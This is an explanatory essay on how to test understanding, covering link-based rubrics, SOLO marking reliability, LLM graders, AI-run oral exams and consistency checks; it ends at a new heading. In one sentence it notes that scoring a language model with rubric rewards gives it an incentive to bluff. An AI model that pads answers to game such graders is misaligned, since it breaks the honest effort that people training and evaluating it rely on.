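Atomic criteria prevent a marker from giving credit for a general impression. But facts are much easier than connections to turn into yes/no questions, so a hurried rubric writer ends up listing facts, and a pupil who recites them gets full marks. Atomic criteria can also miss contradictions. A pupil who gives the whole explanation and then adds that metal is naturally cold loses no marks unless a criterion covers false statements.

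Chen and colleagues want the criteria in a rubric to be independent of one another. This is difficult when marking connections, because a writer can hardly connect two facts without stating or implying both. The marker therefore needs to decide in advance whether stating a connection also earns the points for the facts it joins.

### A six-point rubric for the spoon

A rubric for the spoon question might have four fact criteria and two link criteria, each worth one point. Take the recited list from the SOLO table and compare it with this answer:

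> Heat flows from the warm hand into the cooler spoon. Metal conducts heat well, so the skin cools faster on the metal one. We feel the temperature of our skin, so the metal spoon feels colder.

| Criterion | Recited list | Linked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: metal conducts heat well | 1 | 1 |
| Fact: wood conducts heat badly | 1 | 0 |
| Fact: heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones | 1 | 1 |
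| Fact: both spoons are at room temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Link: metal conducts heat better, so the skin cools faster on it | 0 | 1 |
| Link: the skin cools faster, so the metal feels colder | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4/6 (67%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| Total with the cap | 2/6 (33%) | 4/6 (67%) |

Without the cap in the last row, the two answers tie at 4/6, although only one of them explains anything. The cap limits the mark to 2/6 unless both links are present, so the recited list drops to 2/6 while the linked answer stays at 4/6.

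Giving the links more points has a similar effect. If each link is worth four points, the list gets 4/12, again 33 per cent, and the linked answer rises to 10/12, or 83 per cent. The two methods differ most for a pupil who gives all four facts and one of the links. The cap lowers this pupil's mark from 5/6 to 2/6, the same as the list, while heavier links give 8/12, or 67 per cent. A cap therefore suits a mark that certifies understanding, and heavier links suit one that records progress towards it.

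*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) proposes a related rule for exams in which an AI system questions students in a typed conversation. Students earn points for each reply, so without limits they could get a high score by answering dozens of easy questions. Mikhelson therefore caps the points for each topic at each level of difficulty. In an example from an economics course, a student who answers only foundational questions about supply and demand can earn at most 10 of the topic's 30 points.

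### What the cap costs

Some people who fully understand the subject will lose marks. An engineer might write, "Metal conducts heat well and wood doesn't, so your hand cools faster on the metal." The engineer thought it too obvious to mention that a faster-cooling hand feels colder, so the answer has two facts but only one link, and the cap reduces its score from 3/6 to 2/6. A writer who gave both links but no separate facts would also get 2/6. Markers can avoid most of these losses by telling writers to spell out every step and by giving credit for facts that a link plainly implies.

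People writing in a second language may explain a connection without the usual connecting words. "Metal take heat quick, hand become cold, metal feel cold" has none of those words but contains both links. Clear and colleagues found that their raters often disagreed over answers by students who wrote English as a second language, because one rater saw an empty phrase where another saw something deeper. A marker can accept a labelled diagram with arrows from metal to skin to sensation, since the criterion concerns the connection and not the grammar.

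Memorised links are harder to deal with. A pupil who has memorised the textbook's explanation meets both link criteria, so the cap doesn't apply and the pupil gets 6/6. Offering marks for links can even encourage bluffing. The students in the programming exam knew that describing the code's purpose would earn more marks than describing its lines, and Clear and colleagues worried that students would guess the purpose and raters would have to guess which students had done so. Developers who use rubric scores as training rewards give a language model the same incentive to bluff.

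An unfamiliar case is again the best protection against recitation. In a sauna, the links become "metal delivers heat to the hand faster, so the skin warms faster" and "the skin warms faster, so the metal feels hotter". Someone who reproduces the textbook answer will have the heat flowing the wrong way and miss both links.

The cap also makes the mark depend heavily on two decisions. If a marker overlooks one link in a complete answer, the mark drops from 6/6 to 5/6 without the cap, but to 2/6 with it. The low agreement on single criteria in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* suggests that such slips could be common. Having a second person mark the links is worthwhile, even if only one person marks the facts.

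### Is SOLO marking objective?

Mikhelson argues that students can dispute whether an answer shows "analysis" or only "application" on Bloom's scale, but that SOLO levels rest on an objective difference: whether a reply contains one fact, several unconnected facts or connected ones. In the proposed exams, an AI system assigns each reply a SOLO level, which helps to determine the points. UNSW, an Australian university, more modestly recommends SOLO as a way to help teachers mark qualitative work fairly and transparently.

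Clear and colleagues found that how well raters agreed depended on the question. Three raters independently chose the same category for 8 of the 13 answers about the code that adds up numbers. They were unanimous on 1 of 14 answers about code that prints a square of stars, and on none of 10 about a more complicated search procedure. The raters had trouble deciding where one category ends and the next begins, such as how many details can be deleted from a multistructural answer before it becomes unistructural.

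Those counts make SOLO look worse than it is, because the raters had devised extra categories and could assign more than one to the same answer. Clear and colleagues also calculated how similarly the raters ranked the answers, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.96 for the sum, 0.55 for the stars and 0.61 for the search. The researchers concluded that raters can apply SOLO with moderate consistency, and recommended shortening the list of categories and allowing only one per answer.

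Coleman (2017) collected further results in *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*. In one study, a researcher and a teacher met to prepare and then marked answers from 79 students, but their SOLO ratings correlated at only 0.49. When the researcher marked the same work twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71. In another study, two trained raters' ratings correlated at 0.60 on students' term papers and 0.66 on their answers to case problems. Coleman gives 0.70 as the usual minimum for such correlations.

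The raters of the term papers and case problems also used Bloom's taxonomy, and reached 0.93 and 0.68 with it. This counts against Mikhelson's argument that SOLO is less disputable than Bloom's taxonomy. With samples of only 17 and 11 students, the results hardly show that Bloom's taxonomy is better, but they don't support calling SOLO objective either.

Mikhelson treats the level as a matter of judgement and calls it "the single subjective variable" in the grading. The instructor assigns levels to the 20 replies that the AI system finds most ambiguous, then marks the system's verdicts on 15 others "Agree" or "Disagree". After two or more disagreements, the system uses those replies as further examples and tries again. The instructor can also override any level later, and students can appeal.

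These are sensible precautions, but the check on 15 replies is weak. A system that agrees with the instructor on only 80 per cent of replies would pass it about one time in six, and it gets another attempt after each failure. The instructor also sees the system's verdict before giving an opinion, which may make agreement more likely. In a pilot, 98 students gave their views of the exam, such as how stressful they found it, but the pilot did not measure whether two instructors would assign the same levels.

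SOLO is useful even though it isn't objective. A marker who writes "you listed four facts but didn't say how they produce the feeling of cold" gives the pupil a specific claim to learn from or dispute, unlike a marker who only writes 3/5 for understanding.

### When the marker is a program

Early essay-grading programs could not tell whether one statement followed from another. Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, showed this with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes grammatical nonsense. Engadget (2014) quoted one of its sentences: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." When Perelman pasted a BABEL essay into a writing program called MY Access!, the essay scored 5.4 out of 6, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*.

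Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* reports consistently high scores from every system tested. One was e-rater, which the testing company ETS used for one of the two scores on each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, an admissions test for postgraduate study. The paper explains that such programs measure numerical proxies for good writing, which a writer can put into any text, however incoherent.

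ETS researchers responded by looking for ways to detect BABEL essays automatically. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) observed that human readers recognise them easily because the essays are incoherent. In 2023 the researchers received a patent for a classifier that detects such essays. Perelman's side replied that the classifier solved a problem that did not exist, since no student could use BABEL in an exam. A classifier that detects incoherent essays would do little to catch a recited list of facts, because every sentence in the list makes sense and keeps to the subject.

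Language models can follow an argument far better than those programs could, but they do not mark quite as people do. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. The models also rewarded linguistic features more strongly than human markers did. A model that marks this way could easily give too many marks to a fluent recitation and too few to a blunt explanation.

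A detailed rubric helps models mark more like humans. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found stronger agreement when the models had a detailed rubric and examples of writing. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a rubric directly in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*. Three instructors and four models marked 1,200 exam answers in which students had written Linux commands. The models marked each answer twice, once without the instructors' rubric and once with it. The rubric listed acceptable solutions, common errors and the deduction for each error.

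When the prompt included a rubric, the four models' agreement with the instructors rose from between 0.78 and 0.83 to between 0.84 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The instructors agreed with one another at 0.95. Each model's gain was larger than the gap between the best and worst models with the rubric. The paper describes the prompt without a rubric as also lacking a model answer, but the printed prompt includes one. If the printed version is accurate, the whole gain came from the rubric.

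Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also sorted the questions into four levels, from looking up information to managing running programs. They report that agreement fell consistently as the level rose, and advise teachers to keep the upper two levels for human markers. Their figures for marking with the rubric are less regular:

| Model | Looking up information | Basic changes to files | Combining commands and permissions | Advanced system management |
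|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| GLM 5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |

Claude and GLM agreed with the instructors least on basic changes to files, which the advice would leave to the machine. Only GPT did worst at the top level. The levels are also only a rough guide to how much understanding a question needs, because a command can be at a high level because it is hard to understand or because it has drastic effects on the system.

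By reading individual answers, the researchers found that the models missed a connection between questions that the instructors saw. Students sometimes created a file in one question and used it correctly in the next, but the models took marks off because the file's name did not match the model solution. This happened because the models had marked each question separately. Putting the whole exam into the prompt might reduce such errors, though Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues doubt that it would remove them.

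A teacher who has several models mark the same answer may still miss mistakes that the models share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in mathematics tutoring conversations. Their agreement with the human consensus, corrected for chance, was between 0.52 and 0.60, similar to the two human raters' initial agreement with each other (0.59). The models agreed with one another far more closely, so they probably shared some of their mistakes. Even when two models both find a link in a pupil's answer, a human marker should check a sample of those decisions.

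## Questioning the writer about the text

A marker with a rubric can judge only what the writer wrote. A pupil who has memorised the connected answer about the spoon gets 6/6, while an engineer who leaves out an obvious link loses marks. The marker can correct both mistakes by asking the writer a follow-up probe, which is a question based on their answer. The engineer can supply the missing link in a sentence if the marker asks why it matters that the hand cools faster. If the marker asks the pupil how the spoons would feel at 50 °C, the pupil can't reuse the memorised sentences, because heat would now flow from the spoons to the hand.

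Writers can also avoid whatever they don't understand, since they choose what goes into the text, but in an interview the questioner chooses what to discuss. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a product-management course at New York University whose students handed in well-argued analyses of their own projects. When their teachers questioned them in class, many could not explain a single decision in the work. The teachers thought this happened too consistently to be explained by nerves, although they give no count.

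### Asking people whether they understand

Asking writers whether they understand what they wrote is quicker than questioning them about the text, but less reliable, because people tend to overrate how well they can explain things. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Frank Keil found that people overrate their understanding of helicopters and bicycles, and he published the original experiments with Leonid Rozenblit in 2002.

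In the procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote an explanation showing how each step caused the next. They also answered a question that they could get right only by understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

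People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, according to a later calculation from two of the studies. People overrated themselves less on film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Self-ratings are therefore least trustworthy for causal explanations, which the marker wants to check.

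Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Training in a subject does not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works.

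*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause may be that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how it uses radio waves. Similarly, a pupil may feel that they understand the spoons because they know from experience that metal feels cold. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. A student who wrote an essay with a chatbot's help could then sincerely say that they understand it.

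### How to question someone

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) gives rules for questioning students without helping them. Cho's community college has two full-time physics teachers, too few to interview every student. The agent is a language model instructed to hold a six-minute conversation about Newton's three laws. Most of its rules would also suit a human questioner.

The questioner should first get the student to commit to an answer, such as yes or no, or one of two spoons. Otherwise, students list possibilities, and there is no claim to test. If a student hedges, Cho's agent asks once more for a definite answer.

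Next, the questioner asks for an explanation in everyday words. A pupil who has copied "metal has a higher thermal conductivity" has to know what it means to reword it. If an answer looks pasted, Cho's agent asks the student to say it again without physics terms, but never accuses anyone of cheating. This step can be unfair to people who learned the subject in a second language and know the technical word but not the everyday one. A human questioner could let them use the technical word and ask for an example.

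The questioner then repeats the student's exact words and changes one condition. In Cho's example, a student says that something keeps moving because "it still has push in it". If the questioner repeats this as "because it retains momentum", the student learns the right term for a wrong idea, and the questioner can no longer see the mistake. Early versions of the agent also changed too much at once, for example by moving a bus to the Moon, so Cho could not tell which idea had produced the student's new answer.

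Finally, the questioner should follow up on right and wrong answers in the same way. Teachers often accept a right answer and question a wrong one, so a student may take any follow-up as a sign of a mistake. If every answer gets the same kind of follow-up, students can't use it to tell whether they were right.

### Ideas that hold and ideas that cave

If a student's answer is complete and correct, Cho's agent quotes it and changes one condition to see whether the student's idea still holds (a hold probe). If the answer is wrong or incomplete, the agent quotes it and describes a case that the student's idea can't explain (a conflict probe).

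Suppose the agent asks Ana which spoon feels colder, and she chooses the metal one because "it takes the warmth out of my fingers quicker." The agent quotes her explanation back to her and asks, "Now suppose both spoons had been warmed to 50 °C. How would they feel compared with each other, and why?" If Ana answers that the metal one would feel hotter because it passes its warmth into her fingers quicker, she has kept her idea and applied it to the new case. If she says it would still feel cooler because metal is a cold material, she has abandoned her idea.

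Ben also chooses the metal spoon, but his reason is "Metal is colder than wood." The agent replies, "Thanks. You said, 'Metal is colder than wood.' Now suppose a thermometer on each spoon reads 20 °C. How would the spoons feel compared with each other, and why?" Ben may realise that the metal can't be colder and correct himself by working out that it must be cooling his hand faster. If he insists instead that thermometers can't detect the cold in metal, he still has the misconception.

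| First idea | After the probe | Outcome | Points in Cho's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Held | 2, and a bonus point for surviving a harder probe |
| Right | Abandoned | Caved | 1 |
| Wrong | Corrected | Self-corrected | 1, and a bonus point |
| Wrong | Kept | Misconception survived | 0 |

Ana and Ben both chose the metal spoon, so both would have got full marks on a question that asked only which one feels colder. Even a marker who read their first explanations would have given Ana the same mark whether she was about to keep her idea or abandon it. Cho uses the term "cave detection" for finding correct ideas that students abandon under a hold probe.

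Cho argues that when a student caves under a hold probe, the simplest explanation is that the student's reasoning did not carry over to the changed case. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested children's convictions by suggesting a different answer, which a child might accept out of deference. A hold probe suggests no other answer, so the student has none to defer to.

But a hold probe can still contain a hint. In one of Cho's test conversations, a simulated student says correctly that nothing needs to push a passenger forward on a bus moving at a steady speed. The agent then supposes that the floor is as slippery as ice and asks what the floor is doing to the passenger, "if anything". The student decides that the floor's grip must have been pulling the passenger along. A real student might reason the same way just because the agent mentioned the floor. People also change some answers when they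 merely retake the same test. So when a student abandons a correct answer once, that is a reason to ask another question, but it doesn't prove that the student never understood.

### Replies that show whether an answer was right

A questioner can follow all these steps and still reveal whether the student's answer was right. Cho calls this evaluation leakage. The obvious form is praise, such as replying "Nice reasoning!" to a right answer and "Thanks" to a wrong one. But students can also notice that the questioner gives longer or warmer replies to right answers, or moves on sooner after them. Restating an idea in better words also reveals that the questioner thought it was worth improving.

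If a question reveals whether the student's first answer was right, it no longer measures understanding well. A student who knows they were right has no reason to reconsider. Ana, trusting her first explanation, might just repeat that the metal spoon feels hotter, and the hold probe would no longer test how firmly she grasps that explanation. A student who senses they were wrong may switch answers without seeing why.

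Cho first gave the agent a list of forbidden phrases of praise, but the agent then praised students more. Cho thinks the list showed the model the style it was supposed to avoid. Cho replaced the list with a few permitted opening phrases and the principle that replies to right and wrong answers must be indistinguishable. In eight conversations designed to draw praise, none of the agent's 16 replies contained any. The agent also asks at most two probing questions about each law, plus one more if the student has contradicted themselves, because a long series of questions would suggest to the student that they had made a mistake.

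Even without praise, the agent's questions can give clues. After the simulated bus passenger gave in, the agent asked which way a body would tip if the floor were dragging the shoes forward, and "why don't you feel that?" The student can tell from those words that the dragging isn't happening. Cho acknowledges that the agent's improvised probes sometimes hint at the answer. Conflict probes are hard to disguise because they must introduce something the student's idea can't explain.

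All the evidence about this agent comes from simulation, and no real student has used it in a course. Cho developed it through more than 40 conversations with scripted characters, such as a student who gives in and one who pastes in textbook answers. The character who pastes in answers scored 4 out of 6 plus a bonus point before Cho added conflict probes. Afterwards it scored 0 or 1 in four runs and 3 in the other two. But Cho wrote both the characters and the scoring rules, and models from the same family played both sides of the conversation.

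Simulation can reveal that the agent skips a question or slips into praise, but not how often real students give in, whether they feel doubted when the agent questions a right answer, or whether the scores match those on an established test such as the Force Concept Inventory. The agent also can't tell who is typing, so a student with a friend supplying the answers could still do well. Cho proposes using the scores only as feedback, not for grades.

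### Asking researchers about their own papers

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, September 2026) tested a different kind of questioning on real people, to find out whether researchers who submit a paper understand it well enough to check it, now that an AI system can write one for them. The system reads a paper and the author's statement of what they contributed, then writes questions and a rubric for each. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generates the questions.

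The 31 participants, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in Pittsburgh, each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar one. They received the unfamiliar paper a day ahead, had 15 minutes for each set of questions and could keep the paper open. About half answered the questions about their own paper first. Nobody told them beforehand exactly what the system was for.

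The system asked two questions from each of four families, which Payan and colleagues based partly on Bloom's taxonomy. Average scores were out of 100:

| Question family | What the participant had to do | Own paper | Unfamiliar paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error (multiple choice) | Pick the version of a claim that the paper really makes | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | 36.8 | 14.5 |
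| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper uses without defining it, and say why it matters there | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Failure mode | Name a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down, and say why | 34.5 | 5.7 |
| All questions | | 49.7 | 27.2 |

The planted-error questions did little to distinguish authors from readers, because participants could search the open paper for the answer. The failure-mode questions produced the largest gap. Participants earned no marks for comments that would fit almost any paper, such as that the sample was small. They had to connect a specific condition to how the paper's method worked, much as a link criterion requires.

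Some of the gap came from missing answers, which scored zero. Participants left 23 per cent of questions about the unfamiliar paper unanswered, compared with 6 per cent of those about their own. When Payan and colleagues removed these questions from the analysis, authors still did significantly better on all three families of written questions, but no longer on the multiple-choice family.

### What an AUC of 0.90 means

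Payan and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC) to summarise how well the scores separate authors from non-authors. For every possible pass mark, they plot the share of non-authors who fall below it against the share of authors who do. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen author scores higher than a randomly chosen non-author, with ties counting as half. Scores unrelated to authorship would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

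The AUC for the whole test was 0.90. This means that if each of the 31 own-paper tests is paired with each of the 31 unfamiliar-paper tests, the own-paper test has the higher score in about 90% of the pairs. Without the multiple-choice questions, the AUC rose to 0.934. Those questions alone had an AUC of 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance, and Payan and colleagues recommend dropping them.

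An AUC doesn't show how many people a particular pass mark would misjudge. Payan and colleagues report a best false-positive rate of around 20 per cent, where a false positive is an author whom the test flags as a non-author. At this rate the test would flag about six of the 31 participants over papers they had helped to write.

This false-positive rate can't be judged on its own, because a test that flagged nobody would have a rate of zero. Payan and colleagues don't give the share of non-authors caught at the same pass mark. Suppose it is 90 per cent, and that 100 of a conference's 1,000 submissions come from people who don't understand them. The test would flag 90 of those people and 180 of the 900 genuine authors, so two out of three flagged people would be genuine authors.

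Payan and colleagues point out that peer reviewers disagree about the relative ranking of papers between a quarter and a third of the time. These disagreements are hardly comparable to the test's errors, since a reviewer who ranks a paper low does not suggest that its author is a fraud. Payan and colleagues also warn against treating a failed test as proof that someone broke the rules. Some participants suggested using the scores to choose papers for human review, which would be safer, provided the authors get a fair hearing.

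### Authors who scored badly

Payan and colleagues attribute the false positives mainly to narrow rubrics rather than to the questions. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of their marks. One participant, who scored 22.9 on their own paper, protested, "I made this up myself", after the grader rejected their account of something they had devised. Another objected to having to restate implications that seemed obvious, as the engineer would with the spoon rubric.

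One participant replied to such complaints by pointing out that the grader can judge only the text. This is fair, but then the question should ask for everything the rubric requires. Payan and colleagues recommend this, and also want graders to accept correct answers that aren't in the rubric. Seven participants wanted a back-and-forth conversation, which would let an author explain what the grader had missed. greCAPTCHA doesn't ask follow-up questions.

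Three participants, all junior, scored lower on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Payan and colleagues think these participants probably do lack understanding of their fields. The interviews also suggest other explanations. One of the three was the researcher who protested about the rubric. Another had left the research area for industry, ran short of time and lost marks because of a typing error. The third spent half of the 15 minutes on the first question, but also admitted that the questions had exposed real gaps.

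The opposite mistake also happened. One participant spent only five minutes on the unfamiliar paper, which they recognised as relevant to their research area, and scored 50.6 on it, almost as much as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. On the failure-mode questions, they scored 76 on the unfamiliar paper and 45 on their own.

Payan and colleagues deny that the test only detects which field someone works in. They gave about half the participants an unfamiliar paper from their own field and the rest one from a distant field, and found no significant difference in scores. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for insiders. Payan and colleagues reply that the sample was large enough to show a difference between people's scores on their own papers and on unfamiliar ones. That difference was easier to detect because it was much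 larger and each person took both tests.

### Whether a test of authorship measures understanding

Payan and colleagues had no independent measure of participants' understanding, so they used authorship as a proxy. Authors often understand their own papers, but some do not understand parts of them. One participant scored zero on the background questions about their own paper and acknowledged that they did not fully understand the statistics, which a mentor had helped with. Another, who scored 17.5 on these questions, said that people in their field use certain statistical methods without always knowing why.

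These low scores are errors if the aim is to identify authors, but correct results if the aim is to measure understanding. The reader who nearly matched their own score may be a similar case, because someone who knows the area well might understand a paper after five minutes. So a higher AUC would not always mean a better test of understanding.

The test-maker could raise the AUC by asking about details that only an author would remember. One participant described a question about an algorithm that essentially only that participant could answer, but said the detail made no difference to the paper's main conclusions. Payan and colleagues think such questions may help identify authors even when they seem irrelevant. This may be partly because they test memory. In the spoon example, asking a pupil which paragraph they wrote first would identify the writer but wouldn't show whether the pupil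 understands heat.

The non-authors in the study also had little reason to prepare. Of the 31 participants, 19 spent five minutes or less on the unfamiliar paper beforehand, and nine of those did not look at it at all. Somebody who submitted a machine-written paper and knew that an exam was coming would study much harder. One participant asked an AI system to walk them through the unfamiliar paper and scored only 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper, but they spent only ten minutes preparing. If longer study enabled someone to answer unfamiliar questions about why the method works and where it fails, they would pass because they understood the paper, even though they had not written it.

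Experts could check this more directly by interviewing the same participants, without knowing who wrote what, and judging how well each understood the paper. If their judgements matched the test scores even among genuine authors, that would be good reason to call the test a measure of understanding. The present results show that people who worked on a paper usually explain it better than people who have barely read it.

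### Oral examinations

Universities questioned people about their own work long before AI could write it. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes the viva voce examination at Oxford, in which examiners read the student's work and then ask about it in person. They may also ask about anything else on the syllabus.

Human examiners can adapt their questions, but candidates may then face quite different exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite earlier work suggesting that oral exams become more reliable when examiners share a rubric and set their criteria in advance. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025), a study of doctoral examiners in three locations, found considerable differences in policy and practice that affected how vivas ran. A candidate's result could therefore depend partly on where they take the exam.

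Several groups are now building AI systems to ask the questions. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* describes a proof-of-concept viva simulator that instructs a language model to begin with one open question about a specific detail of the student's text. Ebrahimzadeh, Shibani and Buckingham Shum, of the University of Technology Sydney, developed VivaBuddy, which writes questions of varying difficulty about any text a student gives it. The student gets feedback at the end and can then discuss it with the system.

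UTS's *Coauthorship Integrity*, the university's account of the project, reports that educators and assessment experts found VivaBuddy promising for both giving feedback on drafts and marking. Students had not yet evaluated it. Experts can judge whether its questions look sensible, but only students' answers can show whether the questions distinguish students who understand their essays from those who don't.

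More evidence is available about the spoken exam that Ipeirotis and Rizakos ran at New York University, which 73 students in two classes took as their final exam. An AI agent with a synthetic voice asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. The average exam lasted 22 minutes in the first class and 30 in the second. Three language models from different companies marked each transcript on five criteria, then revised their marks after they were given one another's marks and reasons.

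Before the models read one another's reasons, their agreement on individual criteria was only 0.52 in the first class and 0.65 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Afterwards it was 0.86 and 0.90. The higher figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because markers who read one another's reasons tend to converge whether or not they are right. The figures also don't show that the same student would get a similar mark on a second exam with different questions.

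The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked the first class. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the evidence that the other models quoted, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. The comparison was informal, and the instructor knew the models' scores when reconsidering. The first class averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic that had received little teaching time. After the teachers gave it more time, the next class averaged 2.70. This is mildly encouraging because the exam may have picked up a real gap in what students had learned, although the students, the exam software and one of the marking models also changed.

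Students had mixed views of the exam. In the second class, 66 per cent of survey respondents agreed that it tested their understanding, and 56 per cent found the examiner fair, up from 33 per cent in the first class. But 63 per cent found the exam more stressful than a written one. Some students wanted the same difficulty for everyone and objected to questions that adapted to each student. This complaint applies to any follow-up probe, and examiners can only partly address it, by fixing the number and type of probes and the marking criteria.

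Speaking also puts some students at a disadvantage. One international student said the hard part was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than the material. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams. Writing causes problems too. Three greCAPTCHA participants worried about people who read slowly or work in a second language, and another said the test measured their ability to "info-dump" about their paper as well as their knowledge of it. Letting people choose between speech and writing would help, as long as the examiner asks both groups the same kind of questions.

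Some of the stress came from faults in the questioning. In the first class, 31 per cent of the agent's questioning turns contained two or more separate questions, and a software check reduced this to 11 per cent in the second. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often reworded the question in a way that changed its meaning. It was supposed to choose one of eight cases at random, but early in the first exam period it chose the same case for six students out of seven, so later students could have guessed what to prepare. The agent also treated silence as a dropped call and asked "Are you there?" after five seconds, while students were still thinking. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the limit to 15 seconds for the second class, but the agent still interrupted them, and the researchers now plan to raise it to 30.

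## Checking whether answers agree with one another

A consistency check compares two or more answers from the same writer that must agree if the writer understands. It lets a marker catch some mistakes with less knowledge of the subject than an oral examiner, who has to recognise a right answer. If the pupil who recited that both spoons are at room temperature later tells a teacher that a thermometer would read lower on the metal one, even someone who had never studied heat could see that one of those answers must be wrong.

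The writer should answer the questions separately, in different parts of a test or, for a language model, in different conversations. If an examiner quotes a student's earlier answer, as in a follow-up question, the student can make the next answer agree with it.

### What a contradiction proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to find mistakes in AI systems that are better than people at a task, where nobody can write an answer key. Each check uses a group of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the check can't show which. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning but a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage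 has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament.

A marker can use this check without knowing the correct answers, but must know which answers have to agree. A marker who thinks of metal as a cold material may see a contradiction between "metal feels colder than wood in a cool room" and "metal feels hotter than wood in a sauna", but both are true. The check also works only if the writer read both questions as the marker meant them.

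Agreement between answers proves much less. A pupil who believes that metal is a cold material will say that the metal spoon feels colder both in the kitchen and in a sauna. These answers agree, but only the first is right. A pupil who has memorised a good textbook will also give consistent answers, because the textbook is consistent.

Even a proven mistake is weak evidence about the writer's overall ability. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A search designed to find contradictions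 found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Letting the program examine eight times as many possibilities before rating a position reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them.

Leela was therefore badly wrong about some positions but still a superhuman player. Likewise, one contradiction in a pupil's work is evidence of one mistake, and a marker needs to find several contradictions before drawing any conclusion about the pupil.

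### Paraphrases, reversals and logical relations

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice in different words. A teacher might ask which of two spoons feels colder and, a page later, which one somebody with cold fingers should avoid picking up. Showing the same chess position on a rotated board does this without words. This check catches writers who respond to the wording of a question, but a pupil can pass it by giving the same memorised sentence both times.

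A reversal test checks whether a writer can use a fact in both directions. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported the "reversal curse". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A. They could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. This failure shows that the model can use the fact in only one direction. It isn't necessarily a contradiction, since the model may answer one question correctly and give no answer to the other. People have a milder version of the problem, for example when they have learned a list of foreign words in only one direction.

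A question writer must check that a statement can be reversed. "Metal takes heat from the hand faster than wood does" implies that wood takes heat more slowly than metal does. But "copper conducts heat well" doesn't imply that everything that conducts heat well is copper.

Checks based on logical relations are more demanding because the second answer isn't a copy of the first. A pupil who says that heat flows from the hand into the spoon should also say that the spoon gets warmer. A pupil who has memorised only the sentence about the hand may say that the spoon's temperature stays the same. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in language models from 2023. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes favoured bail for a suspect only after the researchers had added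 a crime to the suspect's history.

In a define-then-use check, the writer explains a concept and then has to recognise or produce examples of it. The best-known study of this kind is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, recognises that it doesn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that were only façades.

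### Why a test that works for people may fail for models

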